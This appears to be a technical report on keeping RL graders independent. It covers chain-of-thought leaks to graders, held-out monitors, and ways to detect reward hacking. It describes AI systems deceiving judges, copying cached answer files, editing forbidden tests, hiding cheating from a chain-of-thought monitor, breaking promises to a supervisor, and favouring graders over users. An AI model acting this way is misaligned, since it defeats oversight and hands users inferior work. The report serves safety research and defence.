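Correct verdicts about single answers didn't carry over much to new questions either. A grader's knowledge led to about one additional corrected answer per hundred new questions. Policies trained with the answer key were no better at choosing which questions to answer than the untrained model was when it sampled 32 answers and abstained where they disagreed. The form of an answer did carry over, and in all eight runs a grader that favoured long answers produced a policy that gave long answers to new questions.

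A policy can inherit a blind spot from an unrelated judge, as a Llama policy did from the Qwen judge. Judges from other developers had the same blind spot, so a majority vote of five judges rejected ten or eleven of the twelve answers and removed 85% of the category in one policy and 95% in the other. A policy can therefore learn the same correlated errors that make a panel less accurate.

The experiments are unusually well controlled, but they cover only small policies, adapters and short answers. Yue and Vance looked for the same effect in a task about refusing requests, but the judges' rejections didn't cluster in categories, so it is still unclear whether the effect occurs there. It is also unknown whether a judge's dislike of something like a certain kind of legal argument would spread the same way through long essays.

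### Success with an unfamiliar judge

Liu, Yu and colleagues found in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (March 2026) that an unfamiliar judge can fail to expose a policy that has learned only the quirks of its own judge. They used scores from OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b as a stand-in for true quality, trained smaller Qwen3 judges on those scores, and then trained policies against the smaller judges. Some judges gave a score immediately, and others wrote out their reasoning first.

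Policies trained with the immediate judges overoptimised in the usual way. Policies trained with the reasoning judges eventually scored very well with gpt-oss-120b, even on new prompts, but they did so by learning a systematic way of deceiving judges rather than by becoming good at the task. The same strategy also earned high scores from GPT-4.1, which had played no part in the training.

The reasoning judges learned by imitating gpt-oss-120b's written reasoning, which proved essential to their success, and GPT-4.1 comes from the same developer as gpt-oss-120b. The experiment therefore shows that a trick can work on a judge that wasn't used to train the policy, but not that it would work equally well on a judge with no such connection. A developer who trained against one of these judges and checked the result with another would have seen both scores rise.

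### Matters of fact and matters of taste

The clearest evidence against same-family favouritism comes from *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026). The benchmark, released that August, gives AI agents data-modelling tasks with a planted shortcut that raises the public test score but fails on hidden data. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 judged whether each of seven agents had cheated, and the agents included models from both judges' families.

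Simply comparing how often the two judges report cheating would confuse favouritism with general strictness. Suppose the Claude judge reports cheating 4 points less often than the GPT judge on agents from other companies. The same 4-point gap on Claude agents would not suggest favouritism, but a 10-point gap would suggest 6 points of it. After this correction, the same-family effects were −0.82 points for the Claude judge and +2.51 for the GPT judge, and both intervals included zero. GLM-5.2, a judge from a different model family than any of the agents, agreed with GPT-5.4 on 96.4% of runs and with Claude on 93.5%.

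The two original judges agreed with each other on 93.6% of decisions. Prasad and colleagues also checked the judges against human annotations. The judges agreed much less on the one task with no real pattern to find, where Claude reported cheating in 11.7% of runs and GPT in 21.0%. The instructions for that task required a finer distinction between looking at forbidden labels and submitting a solution that exploited them.

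BaitBench and *Preference Leakage* reach different conclusions partly because their judges gave different kinds of verdict. The BaitBench judges could see how each solution had performed on the hidden data. Cheating usually produced a large gap between the public and hidden scores, so the verdict depended little on taste. In *Preference Leakage*, the judges chose between open-ended answers without such evidence, so a preference for a certain format or tone could decide the verdict. Within that study, too, leakage was smallest on mathematical questions and larger on writing.

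Roytburg and colleagues found a similar but less consistent pattern. Their control removed about 99% of the apparent self-preference in mathematics and 89% in programming, compared with 79% for general instructions and 68% for truthfulness. Multiple-choice questions on factual knowledge were an exception, as several large models still favoured their own wrong answers by 17 to 23 points.

The evidence given to the judge is therefore a more reliable guide than the subject matter. Five judges grading from memory taught a policy not to state the capital of the Roman Empire, even though it is a matter of fact. When Yue and Vance gave the Qwen judge the reference answer, the policies trained with it refused none of the questions about capitals of former states that they had been able to answer. Where possible, developers should give a grader something to check the answer against before considering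 which model family the grader comes from.

### A lineage check before training

A *lineage check* is a written record of where each part of the system came from. It belongs alongside the record of which prompts went into which data split, because two models can share ancestors even if their splits don't overlap. For the policy, every grader, the aggregator and any model used as an anchor, the record should cover:

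| What to record | What it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Base model, exact version and family | A common starting point, which makes shared errors and subliminal learning more likely |
| Models that wrote any of the fine-tuning text, and those models' own teachers | Preference leakage, including through an intermediate model |
| The share of text from each source | The likely strength of the leakage, which grew with the share and had no safe minimum |
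| Who or what supplied the labels | A judge's taste passed on through preferences or through the aggregator's fit |
| Earlier policies whose outputs trained a grader | A grader adapted to the policy's habits |
| Training method, adapter rank, penalties and system prompt | Conditions under which hidden traits transferred in experiments |

For example, a developer may have three models with unrelated names: a policy based on Qwen, a judge based on Llama and a held-out judge from OpenAI. If the developer finds in the record that GPT-4o wrote most of the policy's fine-tuning text and labelled the data used to fit the aggregator, then the policy and the aggregator are both linked to the one judge that was supposed to be independent.

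Companies often don't disclose what they trained their models on. In that case, the relationship between two models should be recorded as "unknown", which shouldn't be treated as "unrelated". Two tests can provide some of the missing information before training starts.

The first adapts BaitBench's comparison. The developer has the suspect judge and an outside judge score answers from the policy and from an unrelated model. If the suspect judge gives the policy's answers 0.80 on average and the unrelated model's 0.70, while the outside judge gives them 0.72 and 0.68, the suspect judge favours the policy by (0.80 − 0.72) − (0.70 − 0.68) = 0.06 relative to the outside judge. The developer can't tell from this number which judge is right, so a large value is a reason to label some of those answers by hand.

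The second test follows Yue and Vance's advice and checks for blind spots that all the judges may share. The developer takes answers that the untrained policy gives consistently, or that an audit has confirmed, and counts each judge's rejections by kind of question. The counts need to be separate because a judge can reject nearly all the capitals of former states and still have a normal total rejection rate. If a judge rejects most of the good answers of one kind, the developer should give it references for that kind, relax its threshold or exclude its grades on those questions from the reward.

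If a lineage check finds that two judges are related and the developer can't replace either, it is usually better to use both in the reward than to train on one and hold out the other. A related pair adds little to a panel, but a held-out judge with the same weaknesses as the training judge would approve the answers it was meant to catch.

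## Leaks through what each part can read

A lineage check covers what the policy and its graders shared before training. During training, each part also reads text that the others produce, and one field sent to the wrong place can link two models with no shared history. Through such mistakes, graders can read reasoning that the developer meant to keep from them, and the policy can learn what its graders reward.

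### Graders that read the chain of thought

Developers check on the policy by having people or monitoring programs read its chain of thought for signs that it is guessing, exploiting a test or concealing something. This works best when nothing in training rewards the policy for making its reasoning look good. A grader that reads the reasoning may give an answer a lower score after "I can't solve this, so I'll write something plausible" than after confident working. The policy can then raise its reward by dropping the admission while still guessing. Deliberately penalizing bad reasoning creates the same incentive, but most disclosed cases of it were accidental.

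*Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, a critical post from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes three such leaks at Anthropic. In the most recent, a technical error exposed the chain of thought to the reward function in about 8% of the training episodes of Claude Mythos Preview. The same error had already affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 without anyone noticing. Anthropic traced it to tasks involving operating a computer through its graphical interface, office work, and a small set of science and engineering problems. An earlier, separate error in Opus 4.6 affected fewer than 0.01% of samples, concentrated near the end of training. The leak in Opus 4 seems to have resulted from confusion rather than a bug, since Anthropic had not clearly prioritised keeping the reasoning out of training.

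Redwood Research thinks that auditing 100 random samples of the exact text the graders received would probably have caught the 8% error. The chance that all 100 would miss it is 0.92¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 4,000. For the smaller error, which has a rate of 0.01%, 100 samples would catch it only about 1% of the time, and a 95% chance of catching it would take roughly 30,000. An automated test is more practical for rare errors. It changes only the chain of thought in finished episodes and scores them again. If the reward changes by more than the grader's ordinary variation, the reasoning is reaching the grader. The post's rough estimate is that a couple of person-weeks would have been enough to set up a reasonably reliable process for catching faulty environments before training.

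It isn't clear how much harm the exposure did. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research guesses that Claude models put noticeably less of their reasoning into the chain of thought than OpenAI's models do, largely because of training, but he doesn't think these incidents are the main cause. Claude models don't sharply separate thinking from answering and sometimes reason in the answer itself, so training pressure on the answer affects the reasoning even without the exposure. Baldo and colleagues' policy showed the same kind of spillover with a reward model that had no access to the reasoning.

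### OpenAI's incident

In May 2026 OpenAI disclosed that it had made the same mistake, which the post on Anthropic had praised it for apparently avoiding. OpenAI had built a system that automatically detects training on chains of thought. When it ran the system over past training runs, it found that some LLM graders had read the policies' reasoning during the training of several recent models. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of the episodes.

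OpenAI investigated and concluded that substantial damage was unlikely. It showed a draft to outside reviewers, who published their assessment in Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*. The reviewer mostly agreed, and wrote that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern that the news would otherwise have caused. Three findings did most of the work:

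- Graders that saw the chain of thought agreed with graders that didn't about as often as two versions of the blind grader with slightly different prompts agreed with each other.
- A score for how well monitors can use the chain of thought stayed fairly constant over the affected training. OpenAI also reran the training of GPT-5.4 Instant and found the score unaffected, though it did not rerun GPT-5.4 Thinking.
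- In separate experiments, OpenAI trained on chains of thought and looked for changes in several of their properties, such as how confident they sound. All but one of these experiments put pressure on more samples than the accident had in any released model, and the properties did not change substantially.

All of these tests could miss a very narrow effect. Suppose the policy's reasoning mentions wanting to gain power in 0.1% of the episodes scored by the faulty grader, and the grader lowers the reward only in those episodes. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, that would be 1.5% × 0.1% of episodes, or 15 in a million. (The review's figure is ten times as high.) The policy could learn to stop mentioning the goal without losing it. Since the rest of its reasoning would look the same, the monitorability score wouldn't change. A monitor would probably still catch such a model when it planned something harmful,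 but the developer would have lost the evidence that anything was wrong. Redwood Research estimates a chance of around 3% that training suppressed mentions of a desire for power or something similarly worrying. OpenAI staff called the scenario unlikely but could not share their reasons.

OpenAI's own experiments don't settle this, because training may change different properties of the reasoning at different speeds. A policy might learn to drop a rare admission much sooner than it learns to sound confident. The review also depends on trust in OpenAI. The company added answers to the reviewer's most important questions, but the reviewer would not have found the evidence convincing if they had assumed the company reported selectively.

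### Measuring how much the hidden text counts

Agreement rates are too coarse to detect small leaks. Two blind graders with different prompts might disagree on 3% of outputs, and that variation would hide a leak that changes 1% of verdicts. Redwood Research proposes measuring the leak more directly by scoring the same outputs with and without the chain of thought, then dividing the average difference by the standard deviation of the reward.

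Here are four invented answers to one question:

| Answer | Score without the reasoning | Score with the reasoning | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |
| 3, whose reasoning admits to guessing | 0.7 | 0.5 | −0.2 |
| 4 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |

The average difference is −0.05. Dividing it by 0.18, the standard deviation of the scores that served as the reward, gives a measure of −0.28, which would be a very large leak. The leak also reverses what the policy learns from answer 3. Under GRPO without division by the standard deviation, that answer's advantage would be +0.10 with a blind grader but is −0.05 with a grader that reads the admission.

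The average alone can mislead in both directions. An equal bonus for every answer makes the average large but has no effect under GRPO. If half the answers gain 0.1 and the rest lose 0.1, the average is zero, but the scores still change what the policy learns. The standard deviation of the differences, divided by the same 0.18, is therefore worth computing too. In the example, this ratio is 0.48.

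LLM judges also vary from one reading to the next, so small effects take many outputs to detect. Redwood Research suggests averaging over several wordings of the grading prompt. Suppose that after this, random variation still gives a single difference a standard deviation of 0.3, measured in standard deviations of the reward. An average effect of size m stands two standard errors above zero once the number of outputs reaches (0.6/m)²:

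| True average effect | Outputs needed |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 3,600 |
| 0.001 | 360,000 |
| 0.0001 | 36 million |

Effects too small to measure can still matter, because they add up over a long run. Each episode pushes the policy slightly. If the pushes always point the same way, their total grows in proportion to the number of episodes N. Random pushes partly cancel, so their total grows only with √N. Suppose each episode adds a consistent push of 0.001 and a random push of size 1. After 10,000 episodes, the consistent pushes total 10 and the random ones about 100. After 100 million, the consistent pushes total 100,000 and the random ones about 10,000.

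Redwood Research turns this into a rule of thumb. If the chain of thought's effect on the reward has a standard deviation 10⁻⁴ times that of the whole reward, N episodes change the reasoning about as much as 10⁻⁴ × N episodes in which the reasoning alone decided the reward. A run of 100 million episodes would then change the reasoning about as much as 10,000 episodes that graded only the chain of thought. The rule follows from simple policy gradients with small steps, and the reviewer knew of no strong evidence against it, but nobody outside the large companies can check it at the relevant scale. The reviewer's guess for GPT-5.4 Thinking assumes a training run of ten trillion tokens. If the faulty grader scored 1.5% of them and the reasoning changed 1% of its verdicts, 1.5 billion tokens were affected, which may be more reinforcement learning than in almost any published experiment on the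 subject.

How quickly a weak pressure changes a given trait is a separate research question. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) proposes a formal framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common.

A developer can test how the grader reacts to the rare admissions that worry the reviewer by inserting them into a few hundred ordinary chains of thought and scoring those again. This works better than random sampling, because a penalty that applies to one chain of thought in a thousand barely changes the average score, and a random sample of 1,000 has a 37% chance of containing no such case. The test only finds reactions to sentences that somebody thought of inserting.

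### Answer files within the policy's reach

In the other direction, a policy with tools may open a file containing the answers. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes several months of running self-improving agents that reviewed contracts and code. A second model rewrote the agents' instructions, and the system kept the versions that scored better. No parameters changed, so the instructions take the place of the policy here.

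In early runs, agents could read the directory where the system had stored the results of previous evaluations. They opened the cached results, found the expected answer to the current case and copied it word for word. On a suite of 47 contract cases, they scored 100%. After the files were purged and all tools removed, agents with the same instructions scored 68.1%. Across six suites, runs with access to the files always scored 100%, while clean runs scored between 35.3% and 88.9%.

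Some of the gap could come from the missing tools rather than the missing answers. Wahi had to add a forceful instruction to stop agents from looping on tool calls in environments without tools. Purging the files but leaving the tools in place would give a cleaner comparison. But copying certainly happened, since one agent wrote in its recorded reasoning that it would output the expected text exactly.

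Wahi noticed the cheating because of a mistake in the test suite. One case required the agent to flag the full stop in a standard preamble as a fatal violation. No honest analysis of the contract would give that answer, but the agents with file access did. Wahi now plants impossible cases so that a perfect score triggers an audit. In reinforcement learning, the reward has to exclude scores on these cases, or training will reinforce the cheating they are meant to expose. A policy could also learn to fail these cases deliberately, although Wahi has not seen this.

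A model can discover what a grader favours even when the answers are hidden from it. In another of Wahi's loops, the model rewriting the agent's instructions found that the judge of explanations favoured certain stock terms, so it instructed the agent to wrap every explanation in boilerplate full of them. The share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent became no better at finding defects.

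### Limits for whoever tunes the graders

A program that tunes a judge can overfit in the same way. The judge prompt from Wahi mentioned earlier exactly matched the reference scores for code quality 80% of the time on its tuning set, but only 51.9% of the time on the full suite. The tuning set held 15 of the suite's 54 software directories, so the prompt must have done worse than 51.9% on the other 39. If it matched 12 of the 15 and 28 of the 54, it matched only 16 of the other 39, or 41%.

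Senior engineers scored the first 15 directories, and a model calibrated on their scores labelled the other 39. The drop therefore combines overfitting with a change in the source of the labels. The 80% was also an unreliable estimate, with a standard error of about 10 points, because it came from only 15 directories.

Wahi's later system restricts what each component can read. One coordinating program holds all the tools and files. The models that diagnose failures, propose changes and review them receive only text about training cases. The coordinator extracts only a single pass rate from the held-out cases, with no details of failures. On the largest suite, with 81 training and 19 held-out cases, one round of optimisation raised the training pass rate by 11.1 points and the held-out pass rate by 10.5, which suggests a real improvement. Most other held-out sets had four to eight cases,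 too few to detect anything but severe failure. All these figures come from single runs with one family of models.

The program that collects the scores needs limits as well. In an early prototype, the optimiser replaced the judge's whole scoring rubric with a placeholder. The judge then returned prose without any scores, and the program silently recorded a 3 out of 5 for every quality. Because the human scores were close to 3, the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the system promoted the broken prompt as the winner.

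### What the policy has learned about its graders

Clearing the policy's workspace doesn't remove what it learned in earlier training. After long reinforcement learning, a policy may know in general how graders work, and may act on that knowledge. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) use the term *reward-seeking* for a model that represents its grader and bases its behaviour on what it believes the grader rewards. The study, published in July by OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, examined checkpoints from a capabilities-focused training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training.

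When a late checkpoint was asked for a random odd number alongside a stray block of data describing a grader that rewarded even numbers, it returned 4. Another found a grading file in its workspace and added irrelevant code because the file checked for it. The researchers chose these transcripts because they were striking, but on their tests for reward-seeking, two checkpoints took actions aimed at the grader in 39–42% of transcripts.

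A model's tendency to serve the grader rather than the user is hard to measure because the two behaviours are identical whenever the grader rewards what the user wants. Stating a conflict between them in the prompt doesn't work well either, because some models recognised the conflict as a test and sided with the user, expecting a grader to reward that.

Højmark and colleagues therefore changed the model's beliefs by training it on invented documents, such as news articles, internal memos and style guides. In one version of the documents, OpenAI's grader rewards a feature f of the code and users prefer its opposite. In the other version, the preferences are swapped. Each pair of preferences took about 9,000 documents, or 20 million tokens. The researchers trained one copy of the model on each version, gave both copies the same tasks, and compared how often f appeared:

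gap = rate of f when the grader wants f − rate of f when the grader wants the opposite.

A positive gap means that the model follows the grader. The documents have to give the grader a different preference from someone else's, because in preliminary tests that described only one party's preference, models inferred that everyone else shared it. Following the grader then looked the same as trying to please the user. The first experiments used stylistic features, such as single or double quotation marks.

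To validate the method, the researchers trained three models, each to please a known party (the grader, the users or OpenAI's leadership). On short programming tasks, the gaps always favoured the party that the model was trained to please.

Across the o3 checkpoints, the average gap in the grader's favour on 14 coding evaluations trended upwards over the run. Gaps between parties other than the grader stayed comparatively flat. The trend varied between evaluations, so it doesn't hold for every kind of coding task.

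The next experiment replaced style with honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, and could then complete the task only by breaking the promise. This is how often it did so:

| Checkpoint | Documents: the grader rewards completing the task | Documents: the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

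In both columns, OpenAI's leadership wants the opposite of what the grader rewards. The late checkpoint therefore broke its promise most often, 87% of the time, when the documents described leadership as wanting honesty. That was close to its rate before it had read any documents, so the large change came from the documents in which the grader rewarded honesty. This is consistent with the model having already learned in training that completing tasks is rewarded. A second test, in which the model could falsify regulatory reports, gave a similar pattern.

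Training on reward hacking strengthened the tendency. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a shorter account of the same study, compares OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b with a version that Redwood Research trained to hack. The average gap was 33 points for the original and 86 for the version trained to hack. The gap changed far less for a hacking version of another model, Kimi K2.5.

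Training on 20 million tokens of documents is a heavy intervention, and Højmark and colleagues can't rule out that some unnoticed difference between the documents favoured one party. Their results also come from unfinished checkpoints rather than the o3 that OpenAI released, and mostly from coding tasks.

The one known attempt to reproduce the main finding on another model, *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026), did not find the effect. It applied the method in December to Olmo 3, an open model whose developers publish checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning with exactly checkable rewards. A course project on a different model doesn't refute the o3 result, but it does count against assuming that reinforcement learning automatically produces reward-seeking. *tracing eval awareness emergence through training of olmo 3* reports that the share of outputs mentioning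 being tested fell sharply during preference training, then rose again during this reinforcement learning stage. A model can evidently become more alert to tests without siding more with the grader.

Reward-seeking makes held-out graders less effective, because a policy that has learned what graders generally reward can score well on them too. The experiment also showed that documents about a grader changed the model's behaviour once they were in the training text. Developers should close this leak by keeping grading instructions, design notes and old evaluation logs out of the data used to train the policy.

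### Who may read what

As of September 2026, OpenAI's stated practice is that automated graders do not see the chain of thought during reinforcement learning. People at the company had reportedly worked hard to keep reasoning out of training even before the May disclosure, but it took an automated scan to find the exceptions. The table below therefore gives a test for each limit. The tests need repeating whenever a new kind of task is added to the run, because one faulty environment can reopen a leak.

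| Part | May read | Should not read | How to test the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | The prompt, and the files and tools the task requires | Reference answers, hidden tests, cached results and grading instructions, whether in its workspace or its training text | Compare its scores with those in a purged workspace that has the same tools. Plant impossible cases whose scores stay out of the reward. Measure the grader gap on several checkpoints. |
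| Graders | The prompt, the final answer, and references or test results to check it against | The chain of thought, the other graders' scores, and the name of the policy | Log the exact input and audit samples from every kind of task, with extra samples from late in training. Change only the chain of thought and score again. |
| Aggregator | The training graders' scores, with missing ones marked as missing | The answer's text, the training step, and the held-out grader's scores | Replay stored scores with everything else changed and confirm that the reward is identical. Send it an unreadable verdict and confirm that it reports an error. |
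| Whoever tunes the graders or the aggregator | The tuning data, and one overall result from the held-out data | Individual held-out cases and their failures | Record every use of the held-out data. Compare the result on the tuning data with the result on fresh labels from the same source. |

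## Checking during training that the separation holds

Limiting what each part can read closes the known leaks, but the policy can still exploit errors that the graders had from the start. Held-out graders are the main way to notice this during a run.

### Which graders to hold out

When graders make similar mistakes, holding one out as a check makes the combined grade only slightly less accurate. If each grader's error has variance 1 and the correlation between errors is 0.5, the average of five graders has an error variance of 0.60 and the average of four has 0.625. An exact checker is harder to hold out because its errors are mostly unrelated to those of the other graders, which makes it the most valuable grader both for the reward and for checking. The developer can use it for both by splitting the questions with known answers, with some used for the reward and the rest kept for checking.

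A grader that the policy could easily learn to evade belongs outside the reward. The main evidence comes from *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025), which tested a monitor both outside the reward and as part of it. The researchers first kept it outside. While a frontier reasoning model trained on programming tasks, the weaker GPT-4o read its work and flagged attempts to pass the tests without solving the task. The policy had found two tricks that worked in nearly every environment, ending the program early and skipping tests. A simple text search could identify both afterwards. Of the cases that search found, a monitor that read the chain of thought detected 95%, and one that read only actions and outputs detected 60%.

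The second experiment used a less advanced agent that could edit the tests, although its instructions forbade this. Baker and colleagues counted a solution as cheating if it passed only with the edited tests. A monitor that read only the chain of thought detected almost all the cheating. They then changed the reward so that the agent had to pass the tests without triggering the monitor. The agent solved more tasks honestly and cheated less, but it still cheated at a significant rate, and the monitor now detected almost none of it. The agent described a sensible plan in its reasoning and then edited the tests.

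For roughly the first quarter of the run, training against the monitor produced more honest solutions without increasing undetected cheating. After that, undetected cheating rose quickly. Baker and colleagues could see this change only because they had built tasks in which a program could recognise cheating. Their monitor was also unusually easy to fool, since it never saw the edits. Even so, the result supports hiding the chain of thought from the graders that set the reward while letting a held-out monitor read it.

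Monitors that read only the output have similar problems. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, trained Qwen3-4B on programming problems in which it could overwrite the function that ran the tests. They penalised every answer that an LLM judge flagged, but most of the ten runs still ended in reward hacking. The hacks had come to look more innocent. In 29% of them an explanation followed the code, and 21% included neatly labelled test printouts, compared with 5% for each in unmonitored runs.

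They also simulated monitors by randomly flipping 10% or 30% of the true labels. Penalties from these monitors worked as well as or better than penalties from real monitors of equal or higher accuracy, because random errors have no pattern for a policy to learn. A monitor's accuracy before training is therefore a poor predictor of how well it will hold up as part of the reward.

Training against a monitor sometimes works. With more careful designs, Wong and colleagues reduced hacking to its level before training in some experiments on medical chat and biographies. But a run with little hacking can still be misleading. One of their monitors was a probe, a small classifier that reads the policy's internal activations, fitted on earlier hacking runs. It suppressed hacking in new runs too, but the policy's activations still shifted in a way that lowered the probe's scores. Once a monitor has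 contributed to the reward, the developer needs a different one as a check.

### Predicting the first exploit

Before training, a developer can estimate which of the graders' errors the policy is likely to find. A policy learns a trick only if it happens to produce the trick and the grader rewards it. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, multiply the two rates to get a pattern's *exposure*. With 256 answers per training step, three invented patterns might compare like this:

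| Pattern | Share of the policy's answers | Share the judge accepts | Rewarded answers per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| A lone bracket | 0.3% | 90% | 0.7 |
| A bare claim that the answer is correct | 2% | 60% | 3.1 |
| A single word such as "True" | 4% | 10% | 1.0 |

The judge is most vulnerable to the bracket, and the policy writes the single word most often, but the bare claim earns the most rewards, so it should be the first to dominate the policy's outputs.

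Lyu and colleagues tested this on 14 known patterns, seven judges and a 1.5-billion-parameter policy trained on mathematics. The policy exploited a pattern in 12 of the 36 main runs, and in all 12 the first pattern it exploited was the one with the highest exposure. The judge's error rate alone would have predicted that pattern in 6 of those runs, and the policy's habits alone in 2. The time before exploitation began was roughly inversely proportional to exposure.

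In further runs, the researchers recorded their predictions beforehand and named the first exploit in nine of ten cases. The miss is instructive. The predicted pattern had an acceptance rate of 30%, but the judge already accepted 26% of the policy's answers, so the pattern earned hardly any advantage. The size of the advantage also helps explain why all the exploitation occurred on hard problems. If a GRPO group contains eight answers and a share q of them earns a reward of 1, the advantage of each rewarded answer is

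√(7(1 − q)/(8q)).

This is 2.5 when one answer in eight succeeds and 0.5 when six in eight do, so training reinforces a trick that works on a hard problem about five times as strongly as one that works on an easier problem.

To apply the method to a panel, a developer would run the patterns through the whole aggregator and compare their merged scores with those of ordinary answers. The single-grader copies from Li and colleagues' trial runs could supply more patterns.

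The method predicts only the first exploit. In several runs, a pattern with a higher acceptance rate later replaced it. The policy almost never produced these patterns naturally (19 times in 174,760 answers), so Lyu and colleagues added them to its fine-tuning data. Larger policies may find exploits that aren't on any list, and the developer has to look for those during the run.

### Plotting the reward against a held-out grader

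The basic check is to score the same answers at regular intervals with both the training graders and a held-out grader. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) does this every 20 steps with a stronger judge from another model family. The warning sign is a widening gap between the two sets of scores. A constant difference, such as a held-out judge that always scores 0.1 lower, doesn't affect the check because it doesn't change how much the gap widens.

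In Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, the policy learned to answer medical and scientific questions. A training judge checked each answer against a list of criteria, and a held-out panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 checked the same criteria. Every 25 steps, the researchers looked at the criteria that the policy had newly satisfied according to the training judge, and calculated the share that all three panel members rejected:

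| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

By the end of the medical run with the weaker judge, about two thirds of the apparent progress was false. Scores on HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, peaked at step 200 in that run and had lost a quarter of their gain by step 450. With the stronger judge, HealthBench scores were still rising at the end of the run.

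Mahmoud and colleagues also found a stopping signal that needs no judge. They put the criteria into the policy's prompt, drew ten answers, and measured how much less likely the policy was to write those answers without the criteria. This difference shrinks as the policy learns to meet the criteria without seeing them. In all four main runs, the difference reached its best value within 100 steps of the point where the panel's score peaked, whereas the training judge's score peaked at or near the end of every run.

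A held-out panel that uses the same criteria as the training judge can't detect problems the criteria leave out. Mahmoud and colleagues found that, even after training with the stronger judge, judges with the criteria preferred the trained model, while judges without them preferred the original one. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, less concise and less relevant. This is a good reason to give at least one held-out grader different instructions as well as a different base model. A few anchor labels are still necessary, because a policy can learn tricks that also work on unfamiliar judges, as Liu and colleagues' policy did with GPT-4.1.

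The plot is noisy, so the developer should decide beforehand what counts as an alarm. Suppose the difference between two graders' scores has a standard deviation of 0.3 across prompts. With 300 prompts, the standard error is 0.017 for the average gap and, if the noise is independent, about 0.024 for the change in the gap between two checkpoints. A rise of less than 0.05 could easily be chance. Requiring the rise to appear at two consecutive checks, as Lyu and colleagues did, removes many false alarms but delays the real ones slightly.

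### What hidden tests detect and miss

In programming, the natural held-out grader is a set of tests that the policy can't see. A solution that only memorises the visible tests should fail the hidden ones. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2026; first released November 2025) is a benchmark that measured how well this works with finished coding agents. It gave Codex, Claude Code and Gemini CLI 154 hard programming problems, hid up to ten tests per problem, and let the agents edit the visible tests.

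Across the three agents, 14 solutions passed the visible tests but failed a hidden one. Human review found that seven of these were reward hacks and three were *heuristic solutions*, shortcuts that work for many inputs without solving the problem in general. The other four were honest attempts that were too slow or missed an unusual case. A failed hidden test is therefore a good reason to read a solution, but it doesn't prove that the solution is a reward hack.

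Hidden tests also missed three of Claude's heuristic solutions, which passed every visible and hidden test because the tests covered the possible inputs poorly. Hidden tests drawn at random from the same suite as the visible ones have the same gaps. Some hard-coded solutions failed even the visible tests, so a check that examines only successful solutions would miss them.

An LLM judge did better. On the problems with clear specifications, GPT-5 wrongly flagged one honest solution and missed no known hack. But the comparison included only 12 confirmed cases, and the reviewers mostly read solutions that some method had flagged, so they could have missed others. Gabor and colleagues also note that judges have done worse on larger codebases. A third method, which flagged any change to the test files, mostly found Gemini deleting a test script after its correct solution had passed. Hidden tests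 remain useful because they take little compute and comments addressed to a judge don't affect them.

### Dating the onset

When the curves diverge, the developer has to find out what the policy has learned and when it started. The most informative outputs are those that score highest on the reward and those on which the reward and the held-out grader disagree most. Comparing early and late examples is more useful than reading late ones alone, since a habit such as praising its own answers may look harmless until it appears throughout the policy's outputs.

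Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, created runs in which they could date this change. They trained Qwen3-4B on an LLM judge's score plus a bonus of 0.5 for a chosen quirk, such as particular words or self-praise. They placed the onset at the first step where the gap between the scores with and without the bonus and the quirk's frequency among high-scoring answers were both above their thresholds. They tried 12 pairs of thresholds and took the most common result. The policy learned the quirk in six of eight runs, with onsets between steps 68 and 478.

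Quirks that were more common in good answers appeared sooner. During instruction-following training, the favoured words were slightly more common in successful answers and became dominant around step 116, while self-praise was more common in unsuccessful answers and didn't become dominant until step 478.

They then asked several automated detectors to date the six onsets from the logs. The detectors saw the prompts, answers, scoring criteria and combined scores, but not the bonus:

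| Detector | Onsets found | Total error |
|---|---|---|
| Agent built for reading training logs | 6 of 6 | 120 steps |
| General coding agents, four models | 6 of 6 | 198 to 420 steps |
| Fixed monitor that judges each step separately | 3 of 6 | 217 steps for the three found |

The best agent compared early and late answers, guessed at a shortcut, counted how often it occurred and narrowed down when it began. Most of the agent's total error came from one run with a gradual onset. The fixed monitor did no better when it also had the scores. All six runs in this comparison contained a hack, so the table doesn't show how often the agent would raise a false alarm in a run without one. Each run also had a single planted quirk, which is easier to isolate than several developing at once.

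### Choosing a checkpoint is also optimisation

A held-out grader can lose its independence even if its scores are never used in the reward. If developers choose the checkpoint it scores highest for release, that selection inflates the checkpoint's score, just as picking the best of several aggregators inflates the chosen aggregator's score.

Suppose a developer compares 20 equally good checkpoints and each score has a standard error of 0.03, as it would with 100 prompts and a standard deviation of 0.3 per prompt. By the search bound for best-of-K, the winner's score overstates its quality by at most

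0.03 · √(2 log 20) = 0.07

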